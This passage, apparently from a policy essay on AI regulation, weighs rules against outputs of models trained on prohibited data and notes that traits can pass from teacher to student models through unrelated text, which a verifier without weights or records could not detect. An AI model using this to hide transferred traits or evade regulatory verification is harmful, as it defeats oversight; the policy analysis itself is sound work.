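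A law could instead prohibit anything generated by a model trained on prohibited data. This would formally close the loophole, but applied strictly it would soon put almost every developer in violation. If one web page in a million came from such a model, a crawl of 10 billion pages would contain 10,000 of them, and the outputs of every model trained on the crawl would be prohibited too.

A narrower rule could ban only outputs about the prohibited subject. A developer could comply by filtering, as it would for human-written text, and most synthetic data would still be allowed. But traits or skills could still pass from teacher to student through unrelated text. That risk is greatest when the two share a base model, so a regulator could ban all of the teacher's outputs in that case. To enforce this ban, the verifier would need to know which base model the teacher and the student each started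 from, and it would have neither the weights nor a record of a secret teacher.
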